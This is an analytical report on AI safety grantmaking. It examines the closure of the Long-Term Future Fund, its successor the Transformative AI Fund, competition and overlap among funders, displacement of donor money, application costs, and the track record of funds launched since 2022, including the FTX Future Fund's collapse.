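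### How the Long-Term Future Fund closed

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) had nine years of experience to pass on when it closed in August 2026. It had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million, according to EA Funds. The average grant was about $42,000. Many people and organisations got their first funding from the LTFF.

The fund's reputation brought in applicants. One of its managers wrote in 2024 that more than two-thirds of the trainees in each MATS cohort usually applied to it. The same manager recalled serious talks in January 2022 about closing the fund and having another organisation take over its open applications for small grants. Almost three years later, many of the proposed replacements had not appeared.

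By 2026 other funders were making many grants for technical research, policy and career changes. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (Parikh, 2026) gives Caleb Parikh's reasons for leaving the fund, which he led. He and the other managers had other work that seemed more valuable to them. Oliver Habryka, for example, had just started Lightcone Commons. Parikh also thought the field needed evaluators' time less than it needed people who notice neglected ideas and act on them.

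A minority of grants, including many of those he was most excited about, caused the friction with the fund's host, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). They took a disproportionate amount of time and exposed CEA to legal or reputational risk. Over time, he found himself choosing what to consider partly based on what CEA could easily handle. He thought this was a reasonable choice for CEA, but he didn't want to keep making it.

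The managers could have let their successors keep the fund's name. Parikh argued that the fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, so a new team using the old name would start with a reputation it had not earned. Giving What We Can, which advises donors, takes a similar view in *Transformative AI Fund*. It had relied on the LTFF for its recommendations after evaluating it in 2023, but does not extend that judgement to the successor. The new fund therefore lost a place on a list of recommended charities because the name and team had changed.

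The old managers kept control of roughly $2.8 million of the fund's remaining money, most of which was to go through Lightcone Commons. Lightcone Commons has since finished its first round. Lightcone waived its 5% fee because Habryka worked on both sides of the arrangement. A reader welcomed this but pointed out that fees were not the main conflict of interest. In such a small field, grantmakers will often be friends or former colleagues of the applicants.

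### What the Transformative AI Fund started with

The remaining $0.9 million or so went to the Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds launched the same day. Lowe Lundin, its full-time head, had led AI grantmaking at Astralis and run another fund, Meta Charity Funders. Before that he had worked on AI in venture capital and finance. The fund usually gives early-stage projects between $10,000 and $150,000. It focuses on catastrophic risks from AI but may also make a few grants on questions such as whether digital minds can have experiences that matter morally.

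The new fund gained several of the old fund's advantages almost at once. It has the same host and can use the same payment systems. Parikh advises it and, with applicants' consent, may send it promising proposals, including some he decided not to fund himself. But it did not gain the old managers' judgement, and the new team will need years to show that its own is good.

At the LTFF's average grant size, $0.9 million pays for about 21 grants. In the example of great successes, even the skilled grantmaker has a 65% chance of having no great success in 21 grants. So for some time donors will have to judge the fund by its speed and the reasons it gives for its grants. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* describes a full-time team that sees thousands of applications and tracks their outcomes. A new team could not yet have done this for this fund, so donors should read the description as a plan.

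EA Funds promised the fund's first quarterly report before the end of 2026 and asked people to judge the fund by its reports. As of late November, the fund does not appear to have published a report or a list of grants, though the report was not yet overdue. Giving What We Can expects to evaluate the fund in early 2027. In the meantime, Giving What We Can counts the seed money in the fund's favour, because the old managers could have granted that money themselves. The old managers know the work well, so their confidence in the fund has some value. But Parikh was about to become an adviser to the fund, and he wrote that the plan let the old managers finish spending without lowering their bar for grants very much.

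### Do full-time grantmakers judge better?

The LTFF relied mainly on people who spent most of their time on research, policy or running organisations. Parikh thinks this improved their judgement. He thinks full-time grantmakers spend little time building organisations or doing technical work, and that few of them understand any area deeply unless they have worked in it for years, so they find it hard to back an idea that others overlook or look down on. He also thinks they are slow to change direction, partly because of past commitments and partly because they have to seek out information that people doing the work come across every day.

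EA Funds is betting that full-time staff will help the Transformative AI Fund succeed. It modelled the fund on its Animal Welfare Fund, which set an ambitious strategy and raised a lot of money after Karolina Sarek became its full-time head and hired a team. EA Funds considers that change the main reason for the Animal Welfare Fund's success. This example supports the claim that a full-time head can build up a fund, but it doesn't show whether the grants improved.

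Speed is a better argument for full-time staff. EA Funds worries that applicants who wait too long for an answer will start a PhD or take a safer job. The LTFF's managers were often busy with their main jobs. One of them had described most of the team as "very part-time", and in 2024 the fund told a rejected applicant that it had too many applications to give feedback. Parikh accepts that small grants benefit from someone dedicated to processing them, but his objection is about who should judge the ideas.

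A fund also needs enough money to grant to justify full-time staff. If a full-time grantmaker costs $150,000 a year, that is about 4% of the $4 million that Manifund expects the Transformative AI Fund to move in 2026, but 17% of the fund's seed money. Hiring one is worthwhile only if Lundin raises several times that seed money.

A fund could have full-time staff answer applicants, check budgets and arrange payments, while working researchers score the proposals. David T, a commenter under Muehlhauser's post, noted that other fields routinely use part-time external reviewers to widen their evaluations and clear backlogs. In AI safety, it is hard to find reviewers who know the subject but have no stake in the result. Someone who spends most of the week doing research will know which ideas are promising, but will also know the applicants and sometimes compete with them.

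The closure created a chance to compare the two approaches. The LTFF sent Lightcone Commons, where some LTFF managers are evaluators, almost all the applications it had permission to share, and it may send some of the same ones to Lundin. If both published their decisions, donors could see which proposals only one backed and follow what became of those projects. The comparison would be imperfect, because Parikh forwards only proposals he finds promising and Lundin is also an evaluator at Lightcone Commons.

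### Should funds use formal scoring criteria?

A sharper criticism is that AI safety grantmakers have mostly learned from each other. The former head of the Center for AI Policy makes it in seven forum posts on AI governance grantmaking. The center, an advocacy group in Washington, ran out of money in 2025, and five of the field's main funders had turned it down. He had an obvious grievance, but he also had inside experience of another way of making grants.

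He checked the public biographies of the people who worked on AI safety grants at Coefficient, Longview, Macroscopic, SFF and the LTFF, and found nobody who had been a grantmaker at a mainstream foundation. He had spent five years helping about 30 American counties award money for homelessness services. A housing programme there could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised, and up to three for enrolling its clients in health insurance. Independent judges scored the criteria that couldn't be counted, and everyone could see the final ranking.

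The AI safety funders sent him no scores. Coefficient had published six considerations, including an applicant's track record and cost-effectiveness, but said it weighed them "holistically". In its rejection, it raised doubts about his group's political skill without explaining how it had measured that. LTFF managers did give each application a number between −5 and +5 and funded it if the average passed a threshold, then 2.9, but they had no written rule for what deserved a 3.

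Several grantmakers defended their methods to the critic. One LTFF manager doubted that any functional fund had formal criteria and said the LTFF deliberately included people with different principles. Another had once wanted to estimate how much each project would reduce the chance of catastrophe, but decided this was too difficult and that funders mostly had to rely on qualitative judgement. A third expected applicants to game any published target. For example, if a funder counted meetings with members of Congress, an advocacy group could hold pointless ones. The critic replied that a funder could also score the quality of the meetings, and could override the score if it wrote down why.

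His examples refute the claim that no functional fund has formal criteria, but they don't show that criteria would make AI safety grants much better. Reviewers at the National Institutes of Health also score proposals against set criteria but still disagree widely. A shared scoring system could even make a second fund less useful if it leads managers with different principles to make the same mistakes.

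The critic's own account of AI governance weakens his comparison with housing. A county can count apartments, but he argues that funders get hardly any feedback on whether a governance grant reduced the chance of catastrophe. A mainstream foundation would get just as little, so its choice of points would also be largely guesswork. If he is right about feedback, though, Coefficient has learned less from its decade of grants than Muehlhauser suggests, and a new fund has less to catch up on.

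Written criteria have a clearer benefit for applicants. The critic said that if he had known in 2023 what funders expected, he might not have started his organisation, or might have changed its plans. He estimated that half a percent of Coefficient's spending on AI governance, at least $600,000 a year, would pay for staff to write criteria and explain them. A new fund needs no track record to publish criteria, so it can do this before making its first grant. EA Funds has promised to explain a sample of the Transformative AI Fund's grants after making them. That will help donors, but applicants need to know the standard before they spend weeks on a proposal.

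### Can people from other fields learn the work?

The critic's main proposal was that funders hire at least ten experienced grantmakers from mainstream philanthropy and ten people with political experience, and advertise outside the usual circles. A commenter elsewhere on the forum proposed something similar, arguing that experienced grantmakers already know how to judge proposals and manage a portfolio, and could learn the context of AI safety faster than a beginner could learn the whole job. The reply was that knowledge of AI safety matters more for active grantmaking. Someone new to the field can assess a budget, but may not know which organisation the field is missing.

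That exchange followed a proposal for a grantmaking fellowship, which three participants in a writing residency had discussed. One of them hoped to become a grantmaker. They argued that people can teach themselves policy research from published papers, but most of the reasoning behind grants stays in internal documents that funders don't want journalists to read. Fellows could read those documents and help with real grants. Coefficient already pays candidates to do trial tasks, and one participant had earned about $5,000 this way, but these tasks test people more than they teach them.

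Some grantmakers learn the job without having planned to do it. Hazell wrote that he joined Coefficient partly because it was the only AI safety job open to him and his savings were running out. Jenna Parr, another commenter, pointed out that Muehlhauser's four early-career hires had all studied at Harvard or Oxford. Their success is weak evidence of how well Coefficient could train people from less familiar backgrounds.

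Established funds have a large advantage in training. They can show a fellow the file on a failed grant and introduce the person who recommended it, which a new fund can't do. But fellows take up the time of experienced managers, which Coefficient says it lacks, and an established fund may not want to give that time to people who then leave for a competitor. A donor could pay an existing fund to train more people than it plans to hire. Some of them could later start their own funds with several years of experience.

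### When a good reputation gets in the way

CEA's caution is reasonable. If a grant to a political campaigner or a start-up goes wrong, the damage to CEA's reputation affects every project it houses, including many unrelated to AI. The same grant might do little harm to a new fund's reputation. Projects that an established host finds awkward may therefore be among the best opportunities for a new fund.

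The Transformative AI Fund is poorly placed to take them. It can make grants to companies and individuals, and Parikh understood that EA Funds and CEA were improving their procedures for such grants. But it has the same host, so its grants put the same reputation at risk. A fund outside CEA would have more freedom if it could pay for its own legal advice. Tax and lobbying rules would still apply, and a small fund that breaks them may not survive.

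A fund with little reputation to lose also has less reason to avoid making a harmful grant, which makes the unilateralist's curse more dangerous. When another funder has refused a grant to protect its image, a new fund has an opportunity to make it, but a refusal based on likely harm is a warning.

A new fund's freedom to make controversial grants may not last, because success will bring donors, staff and a reputation, each of which will give it a reason to refuse them. In 2024, an LTFF manager still cited the fund's unusual tolerance of controversy as a reason to donate. Two years later, Parikh described tailoring his choices to what his host could accept. The fund may have been bolder than most but still too cautious for him.

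## Do new funds compete with existing ones for staff, applicants and grantees?

A new fund can gain experience quickly by hiring grantmakers from other funds. It may also read proposals that other funds have read and support groups those funds already support. Critics can therefore argue that much of a new fund's work only moves people and money around within the field. Staff moves, grant lists and application figures from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how often that happens.

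### Where new funds find their grantmakers

At least three experienced grantmakers have recently moved between the main funders. Julian Hazell left Coefficient Giving for the Astralis Foundation. Lowe Lundin, who had led AI grantmaking at Astralis, became head of the Transformative AI Fund. Michael Belinsky led the AI safety programme at Schmidt Sciences until July 2026, when he left for the OpenAI Foundation, according to Manifund.

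When a new fund hires someone from an existing one, the field's total grantmaking staff grows only if the old employer fills the vacancy with someone who wasn't already making AI safety grants. If it hires from another fund, that fund then has a vacancy. Some vacancies also stay open, because funds such as Coefficient don't hire candidates below their bar.

Schmidt Sciences may be an example. By 1 November it had not named a successor to Belinsky or announced any awards from two calls for proposals whose decisions were due in the summer. The delay may have other causes. But Manifund estimates that only two people there work on AI safety, so losing the head of the programme could easily slow it down.

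A staff move can still help if the new employer is more short-staffed than the old one. Dividing each fund's expected 2026 giving by its number of AI safety staff gives a rough indication of how short-staffed it is.

| Grantmaker | Old employer, giving per staff member | New employer, giving per staff member |
|---|---|---|
| Hazell | Coefficient Giving, $13M | Astralis, $8M |
| Lundin | Astralis, $8M | Transformative AI Fund, $4M |
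| Belinsky | Schmidt Sciences, $10M | OpenAI Foundation, $83M |

On these averages, Belinsky's move would greatly increase the money placed, and the other two moves would reduce it. But a fund that makes small grants to beginners will always place less per person, and its grants may still be better. Manifund doesn't list Belinsky among the three named members of the OpenAI Foundation's AI resilience team, so he may be working on something else.

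Some new funds brought in people from outside the field's existing funders. JueYan Zhang, who founded the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, had been a portfolio manager at the investment firm BlackRock. Austin Chen came to Manifund from Manifold Markets, a prediction-market company. Their moves left no vacancies at other AI safety funds, and they might not have wanted jobs at Coefficient.

Competition for new hires also changes from month to month. Coefficient was appealing for applicants in May, but its careers page listed no open roles in mid-October, so a new fund hiring then was not competing with it to fill advertised posts. The OpenAI Foundation, however, was hiring for 15 roles across its programmes.

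### Part-time evaluators

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and Lightcone Commons avoid most of this competition by using part-time evaluators who keep their other jobs. Some of them might never have worked for an older fund. A user called TsviBT commented on Muehlhauser's post that he was qualified to judge grants for research on increasing human intelligence, but that he had asked a couple of people whether it was worth applying to Coefficient and heard nothing back. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, apparently the same person, is now an evaluator at Lightcone Commons.

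But the two funds share evaluators. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) names nine of the twelve people who judged that year's applications, and two of them, Nate Soares and Zvi Mowshowitz, also evaluate for Lightcone Commons. Scott Alexander has also worked for both. Counting these three, Lundin and two former managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), at least six of Lightcone's fifteen evaluators have judged grants for another AI safety fund.

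Lightcone Commons charges donors up to 2% of their grants to pay its evaluators. On $45 million, that is at most $900,000, or $60,000 per evaluator if they share it equally. The research or writing they would otherwise have done may be worth more than that.

SFF also takes up some of its grantees' time. In 2026 it asked nine outside organisations for non-binding opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants. Three of the four that Manifund names (the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Foundation for American Innovation) received grants in the same round. These groups know the field, but they were reviewing proposals from their competitors for funding.

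### Did more donors make foreign aid worse?

Economists have studied a similar problem in foreign aid, where many donors hire from the same small group of trained officials. Knack and Rahman (2007), in *Donor fragmentation and bureaucratic quality in aid recipients*, modelled a donor's decision to hire a government official to run an aid project. The hire improves the donor's project, but losing the official mostly harms the government and other donors' projects. A donor who supplies most of a country's aid bears much of that harm and so has a reason to hire fewer officials, while a donor with a 2% share bears very little of it.

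Knack and Rahman tested this on aid-receiving countries between 1982 and 2001, using an index of the quality of each country's bureaucracy. If sᵢ is donor i's share of a country's aid, fragmentation is:

1 − Σ sᵢ²

Knack and Rahman measured the fragmentation of aid as the chance that two aid dollars picked at random come from different donors. Bureaucratic quality fell more in countries where aid was more fragmented. It also fell more where international agencies supplied a smaller share of aid, which Knack and Rahman treated as a sign that donors cared less about each other's projects. These are associations between countries, so other features of countries with many donors could explain part of them.

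*Aid Fragmentation and Effectiveness* (Gehring, Michaelowa and colleagues, 2017) found more mixed effects, using several measures of fragmentation and looking at economic growth and education as well as bureaucracy. Fragmentation was not always harmful, and its effects depended on the outcome, the measure and the setting.

By Knack and Rahman's measure, fragmentation among the thirteen main AI safety funders is rising from 0.46 in 2025 (excluding Astralis) to 0.67 in 2026. Under their model, funds would hire more from each other and worry less about the damage this does. The comparison with aid is weaker in one respect, because an official who leaves a ministry for an aid project stops doing the ministry's work, while Hazell still makes AI safety grants at Astralis, as he did at Coefficient. A closer parallel is a researcher who gives up research to become a grantmaker. AI safety funds can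 also recruit from richer labour markets than the governments in the study could, although people with experience in the field are scarce in both cases.

### How often do funders support the same groups?

Nobody appears to have published a full count of the groups that both SFF and Coefficient fund, but partial lists show a good deal of overlap. Scott Alexander named five groups that he considered short of money. SFF recommended funding for four of them in 2025 and four in 2026, and Julia Wise noted that Coefficient had funded almost all five. Alexander named well-known groups, so this small sample probably exaggerates the overlap.

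These four organisations from SFF's 2025 round, together with FAR.AI and Lightcone Infrastructure, which have also had Coefficient grants, received about $5 million in SFF recommendations that year, or 15% of the round. The true share is probably much higher, since this calculation covers only six of the 89 recommended organisations counted in *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). Muehlhauser wrote that many of SFF's grantees were previous Coefficient grantees, but that he did not know many of the others.

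Newer funds also share grantees with older ones. Manifund names three organisations that Astralis supports. Two of them, the Singapore AI Safety Hub and the Simon Institute, also appear in SFF's rounds for 2025 and 2026.

Anyone with time could make a proper count from Manifund's Trace database, which *Announcing Trace* says readers can download in full. They would have to match grants by project rather than by recipient, because many small groups receive money through another charity. For example, seven of SFF's 115 grants in 2026 go to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, but five of those are for projects with other names.

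Two funders can support the same group without duplicating each other's work. SFF's funding for Lightcone Infrastructure, for example, partly replaced support that Coefficient had cut. In other cases, a larger funder follows a smaller one. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026), four people on its platform granted $143,000 in August 2023 to get the research group Timaeus started. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient.

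The journalism charity Tarbell looks more like a case of two funders sharing one budget. Longterm Wiki's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* (2026) records $816,000 from Coefficient in November 2024, and SFF recommended $783,000 the next year. The second grant may have helped Tarbell grow or let another donor give less, depending on how much money Tarbell could use.

### How much of a new grant is displaced?

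Suppose a project needs $1 million and an existing fund would have given it $800,000. A new fund gives $500,000. If the project can't use more than $1 million, the existing fund has to give only $500,000. The project gains $200,000, and the existing fund has $300,000 left for something else. If the project could use $1.3 million well, the existing fund can still give $800,000, and the project gains the full $500,000.

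| Most the project can use | Existing fund gives | Project gains | Money released |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.0M | $500,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| $1.1M | $600,000 | $300,000 | $200,000 |
| $1.2M | $700,000 | $400,000 | $100,000 |
| $1.3M | $800,000 | $500,000 | $0 |

The project could gain less than this. The existing fund may have offered $800,000 because it thought the last $200,000 of the budget wasn't worth funding. It might then cut its own grant to $300,000, which would leave the project no better off.

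The existing fund can spend the released $300,000 on another project only if its grantmakers have time to investigate one. Cutting a grant from $800,000 to $500,000 saves them very little time, because they still have to assess the original project. If the new fund paid the whole $1 million, the existing fund would save its grantmakers' time as well as its money. So a new fund that wants to relieve an overstretched one should take over whole grants, as BlueDot did when it took on Coefficient's programme for career changers.

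The last two rounds of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) allow a rough estimate of displacement. Jaan Tallinn was the only donor in 2025, and Dustin Moskovitz joined him in 2026. The table compares SFF's recommendations for 2025 with the later ones on its grant list. It includes matching pledges, which a group can collect only after raising money elsewhere.

| Grantee | Tallinn, 2025 | Tallinn, 2026 | Moskovitz, 2026 |
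|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | $0.92M | $0.10M | $0.77M |
| SecureBio | $0.75M | $0.03M | $0.90M |
| Palisade Research | $1.13M | $0.48M | $1.36M |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $1.31M | $0.67M | $3.01M |
| Timaeus | $0.28M | $0.69M | $0.14M |
| All 29 groups with money from Tallinn in 2025 and both donors in 2026 | $13.1M | $8.4M | $15.5M |
| 15 groups with money from Tallinn alone in both years | $8.0M | $9.7M | $0 |

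For FAR.AI, Moskovitz's money seems to have replaced most of Tallinn's, and the total fell slightly. Lightcone Infrastructure's total nearly tripled. Across the 29 groups, Tallinn's grants fell by $4.8 million while Moskovitz added $15.5 million. If Tallinn would otherwise have given the same as in 2025, about 31% of Moskovitz's money replaced money that Tallinn would have given. But Tallinn's grants to the 15 groups that Moskovitz did not support rose by 21%. If his grants to the 29 would otherwise have risen at the same rate, the share replaced is 49%.

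Between half and two-thirds of the new donor's money may have increased these groups' SFF funding. The range is rough because the evaluators change between rounds and the groups' needs may have changed. It also doesn't show whether Coefficient gave any of them less. The displaced money still reached other projects, since Tallinn's recommended total stayed at about $34 million.

A grant that only replaces later funding can still be useful if it arrives early. In the 2025 round, SFF's regrantors paid out about $6.7 million to groups before the main decisions. SFF counted $6.15 million of that towards the groups' final grants, so only 9% was extra money. The rest reached the groups sooner without increasing their total, which matters to a group about to lay off staff. Lightcone Commons has a similar rule: a project's next allocation first repays whoever gave it an early grant.

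Funders can also reduce displacement through their choice of projects. Manifund (2025) advised its regrantors to consider whether Coefficient would fund a project anyway, but not to overthink this, because Coefficient may lack information, misjudge a proposal or worry about its reputation. It suggested that the large funders should already know of any group that had raised more than $1 million. It was therefore less excited about the researcher Evan Hubinger's grant to the training programme MATS than about his grants to people he had mentored there.

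When a group has an unclaimed matching pledge from SFF, a new fund's grant can increase what the group collects from SFF rather than displace it. Matching pledges made up $9.7 million of SFF's $34.3 million in 2025.

### What does another application cost?

The best figures on applications come from grantmaking.ai, a platform that ran a $1 million round with Manifund in 2026. The round received 581 applications and funded 33 projects, with an average grant of about $30,000. *We're building grantmaking.ai* says the round offered grants of $5,000 to $50,000, a range that its organisers thought big funders could not serve.

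If each application took three hours, applicants spent 1,743 hours applying, or about 44 weeks of full-time work. At $50 an hour, that time was worth about $87,000, or 9% of the money they were competing for. This estimate excludes the evaluators' time.

Applying still looks worthwhile for a single applicant. The average application brought in $1,721, or $574 per hour of work. But most of that gain came at other applicants' expense, because the organisers were going to give away $1 million anyway. The field as a whole gains only if the extra applications lead to better choices. Applicants therefore have a reason to submit more applications than would be best overall.

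The results do suggest that a second chance at funding is worth having. Reviewers endorsed 91 projects, so at least 58 of those got no money from the round. Another fund could find good projects among them with little effort. It can also find projects it would not have thought to request. EA Funds expects a meaningful share of the Transformative AI Fund's best grants to go to such projects.

New funds have also made applying quicker. BlueDot's longer forms take about 45 minutes. The GTR AI Safety Fund asks for a CV and a proposal of one to three pages, and aims to give first feedback within 21 days. Coefficient allows up to three months for its open calls, and SFF announced its 2026 results five months after applications closed in April.

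Separate deadlines also make it harder for funders to judge how much money a group needs. Lightcone Commons closed its first round on 23 August, and SFF published its results on 30 September. A group that had applied to both could not tell Lightcone how much it would still need after SFF's decision. Lightcone's evaluators could either wait for SFF's results or guess, and a wrong guess would leave the group with too little money or more than it could use.

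### Can funders share applications?

Several funders let applicants be considered by a second funder without filling in another form. Lightcone Commons imports applications from Manifund, grantmaking.ai and the LTFF. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which pays for research on AI systems that accept correction, ran its first round by email and gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants. It is using Lightcone Commons for its second round.

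Astralis Foundation runs a joint call with Macroscopic. Astralis's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), which Hazell helped draft, offers about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer. The first application should take less than an hour. A researcher with a suitable idea can therefore approach two funds that seldom or never consider unsolicited proposals.

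SFF's separate tracks show how much a second group of evaluators can matter. In 2025, evaluators in all three tracks could consider the same eligible applications. The main track recommended $12,000 for the research organisation Principles of Intelligence, while the "freedom" track recommended about $1 million. SecureBio's entire $754,000 came from the main track. Neither organisation had to apply twice. Some of this disagreement is deliberate, because the tracks have different themes.

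Funders can also share their evaluations. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) contains recommendations beyond the amount Tallinn was providing, published so that other donors could use them. This saves work for a donor who trusts the fund's evaluators.

A shared application gives applicants less of a second chance when the same people read it for different funders. *Find funding fast* reports that grantmaking.ai's first three reviewers were all Manifund regrantors. One of them, Marcus Abramovitch, also leads the Falcon Fund, a $500,000 programme on Manifund's platform. Abramovitch could therefore assess the same project three times if someone applied through Manifund, grantmaking.ai and the Falcon Fund.

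## What became of the funds launched since 2022?

Donors and grantmakers have launched more than a dozen AI safety funds since the start of 2022. These launches are the closest thing the field has to a test of whether new funds add value. For each fund, one can ask whether it brought new money into the field, backed projects that others had passed over, made grants faster than existing funders, and still operates.

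### The FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund opened at the end of February 2022, and most of its money came from Sam Bankman-Fried. In an update that June, the FTX Future Fund (2022) reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. It supported many causes, and AI received only about $20 million, in 76 grants.

The fund's staff wanted to spend their first year testing ways to give money away. Their regranting programme gave more than 100 people budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars each. Staff checked each proposed grant for possible harm and conflicts of interest, and usually approved it within 72 hours. The fund also held an open call for applications and made some grants that its staff found themselves.

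Regranting produced 60 of the 76 AI grants and about half of the AI money. The staff liked it best of the three methods. They thought they would not have known about most of the regrants otherwise, and that these were about as good as the fund's other grants. They also said about 80% of the regranted money went to projects they would probably have been happy to fund on their own judgement. So the regrantors were useful mainly for finding projects, and much less for disagreeing with the staff about which ones were good.

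A quick decision changed the outcome in at least one case. A regrantor read a law student's paper on the treaty that bans biological weapons and offered to pay him to work on biosecurity policy. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, in time for him to choose it over a job at a law firm. But few regrantors were this active, and more than half had made no grants by June.

The open call drew more than 1,700 applications in three weeks, and the fund supported 69 of them. Staff made most decisions within about two weeks, but the work took them twice as long as they had hoped. They had wanted to attract company founders from outside the field, but most of the applications that interested them came from people already in it. A reader pointed out that three weeks gave outsiders little time to hear about the call and work out a plan.

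The fund spent more than half of its money, about $73 million, on 25 grants that its staff had found themselves. The staff had expected the best of these to mostly get funding anyway, and their experience did not change their minds. Most of the fund's money therefore went where it expected to be most likely to replace money from other funders. Only one of the 25 grants was for AI, however, so this displacement probably affected the fund's AI grants much less.

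These were the staff's own judgements, made within four months of the launch. They had partly randomised who received a budget and who could only recommend grants, which might have shown whether having a budget leads people to find better projects. They planned to start a more systematic review in October, but FTX failed in November.

### What the collapse did to grantees

The FTX Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November 2022 (Fortune, 2022). In *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues warned grantees that the fund probably could not pay many of the grants it had promised. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

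Grantees who already had their money could still be asked to return it. Under American law, a bankrupt company can try to recover payments it made in the 90 days before it filed, and FTX had two years to make such claims. According to The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse* (2023), no Future Fund grantee had received a formal demand by April 2023, but some still feared one.

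A group with other donors and unspent money could cope with losing FTX's funding. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit, had spent little of its $1.25 million grant. ARC wrote in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, and that other supporters were happy to replace it. It later returned the grant, minus legal and administrative expenses. ARC acknowledged that deciding whether to return money was harder for groups that had already spent their grants on projects they would not otherwise have started.

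Larger recipients had to deal with FTX's lawyers. Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and EA Funds, paid $26,786,503 to settle with the bankruptcy estate. This equalled everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022, according to its *EV updates*. It paid with FTX's money and with money from other donors who had agreed to this use. In October 2023, FTX also sought a subpoena for information about at least $6.5 million it had given to the Center for AI Safety, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023).

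Existing funders covered part of the loss. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, invited applications from FTX grantees who had never received their money or wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors. It recommended $753,162 to help individuals change their career plans, and made separate grants to organisations. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) received 90 applications a month in early 2023, up from 69 a month in 2022. Bergal (2023) wrote in *April 2023*, a report on the fund's grants, that the fund had raised its bar at the end of 2022 because less money was available. This made grants harder to get even for people who had never dealt with FTX.

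The Future Fund brought new money to the field, but the field didn't keep all of it. Effective Ventures and ARC alone gave back about $28 million, more than a fifth of what the fund had granted by June. Promised money that never arrives can also do harm, because people leave jobs and hire staff expecting it. Before relying on a new fund's offer, a group should ask how much of the money the donor has already handed over.

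### The funds that opened in 2023

The funds that opened in the following year were much smaller. Four of them together planned to give away about $8.5 million to $9.7 million in 2023, roughly 7% of what the Future Fund had granted in four months. The four were Lightspeed Grants, Manifund, a programme at the Foresight Institute, and Meta Charity Funders, a group of donors who support many causes.

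Lightspeed Grants was a new grantmaking process funded largely by an existing donor, Jaan Tallinn. Habryka, in *Launching Lightspeed Grants*, described it as a kind of spin-off from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), intended to let Tallinn and other donors choose between competing ways of distributing their money. About 600 applicants asked for roughly $150 million. The organisers started with $5 million and gave away about $10 million, because more money arrived and let them reverse some rejections.

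Lightspeed Grants had no second round, and Oliver Habryka explained why in a reply to *I'm interested to know why we haven't seen Lightspeed Grants again?* The first round took about eight months of staff time at his organisation, Lightcone, and he paid five evaluators $20,000 each. He thought he would need about $500,000 a year to continue, but had trouble raising money for this kind of work. Coefficient had told him it would fund only Lightcone's work on the forum LessWrong, and soon stopped funding that too. FTX was also suing Lightcone.

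Lightspeed could raise $10 million for grants but not the 5% it needed to keep making them. Lightcone Commons, which Habryka launched three years later, charges donors a 5% fee, which on $10 million would have covered Lightspeed's costs.

Manifund was also looking for money in its first year. Its founder, Austin Chen, had raised $2 million for regrantors and applied to Lightspeed for more. Chen thought funding in effective altruism was too centralised, and wanted to give budgets to between 5 and 20 more unusual people, some with no connection to the movement. A Lightspeed grant might have helped him find new projects, but little of the money would have been additional, because most of it would have been Tallinn's, passed through two new funds.

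Manifund reports granting about $5.9 million to 144 projects in 2025, and $7 million to about 167 projects in the first ten months of 2026. Its regrantors' early support for the research group Timaeus is good evidence that a small fund can find a project before a large one does. Manifund can also make grants within days.

The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund has grown even more, with about one full-time member of staff. It says it has raised more than $30 million, and it has made more than 150 grants since September 2023. Coefficient has credited it with supporting a kind of technical research that Coefficient was slow to fund. Outsiders can't check much else about it. Manifund estimates that the fund has given $47 million in total, but can match only 9% of that to particular grants. As of 1 November 2026, the fund's website had only a coming-soon notice.

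The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, set up its AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million, and distributed most of the money in 2024 and 2025. The outside organisation that administered the fund announced its own closure in June 2025, and the forum took over the fund's administration. The forum last announced new grantees on 11 December 2025. It plans to spend what remains on narrow, urgent research projects, and the fund appears to be winding down. The fund gave company money to independent researchers, but that money seems to have been a one-time contribution.

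The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which former LTFF managers announced as a spin-off in 2023, has published no grants on its website, but it is still active, since it put about $2 million into the first round at Lightcone Commons. The Nonlinear Network let people apply to several dozen donors with one form and attracted about 500 applications in 2023, but nobody appears to have published how much those donors gave. Foresight still makes grants, usually of $30,000 to $100,000. Its current programme covers AI for science as well as safety, and applicants wait about three months for a decision.

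A funder's announced budget may overstate what it gives. The Navigation Fund, the foundation of cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced that it was giving $20 million a year to AI safety, more than twice as much as Lightspeed, Manifund, Foresight and Meta Charity Funders together planned to give in 2023. According to Manifund, the money seems never to have materialised, and the figure has disappeared from the foundation's website.

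### The newest and richest funders

Astralis supported more than 15 groups in its first 18 months. In August 2026 it said it had mobilised more than $60 million of the roughly $100 million it planned for the year. It aims to make $100 million in grants in 2027, so it may not be planning to grow much. Its work in Asia and Europe fills a gap that Benjamin Todd identified in 2024. But outsiders can't tell how many of its donors would have given to AI safety through someone else.

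BlueDot Impact had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million by 1 November, nearly all of them in 2026. Its 1,181 Rapid Grants average about $3,000, while its 95 grants for people changing careers average about $59,000 and account for 62% of the money. Applicants for the career-change grants wait 12 days on average.

Much of BlueDot's money comes from Coefficient, whose 2025 grant is just over a third of the $71 million that BlueDot says it has raised. BlueDot also runs a five-day programme for founders, and its 50 past participants have raised more than $10 million from other sources. This is one of the few outcome figures from any of the recent funds, but capable founders might have raised that money without the programme.

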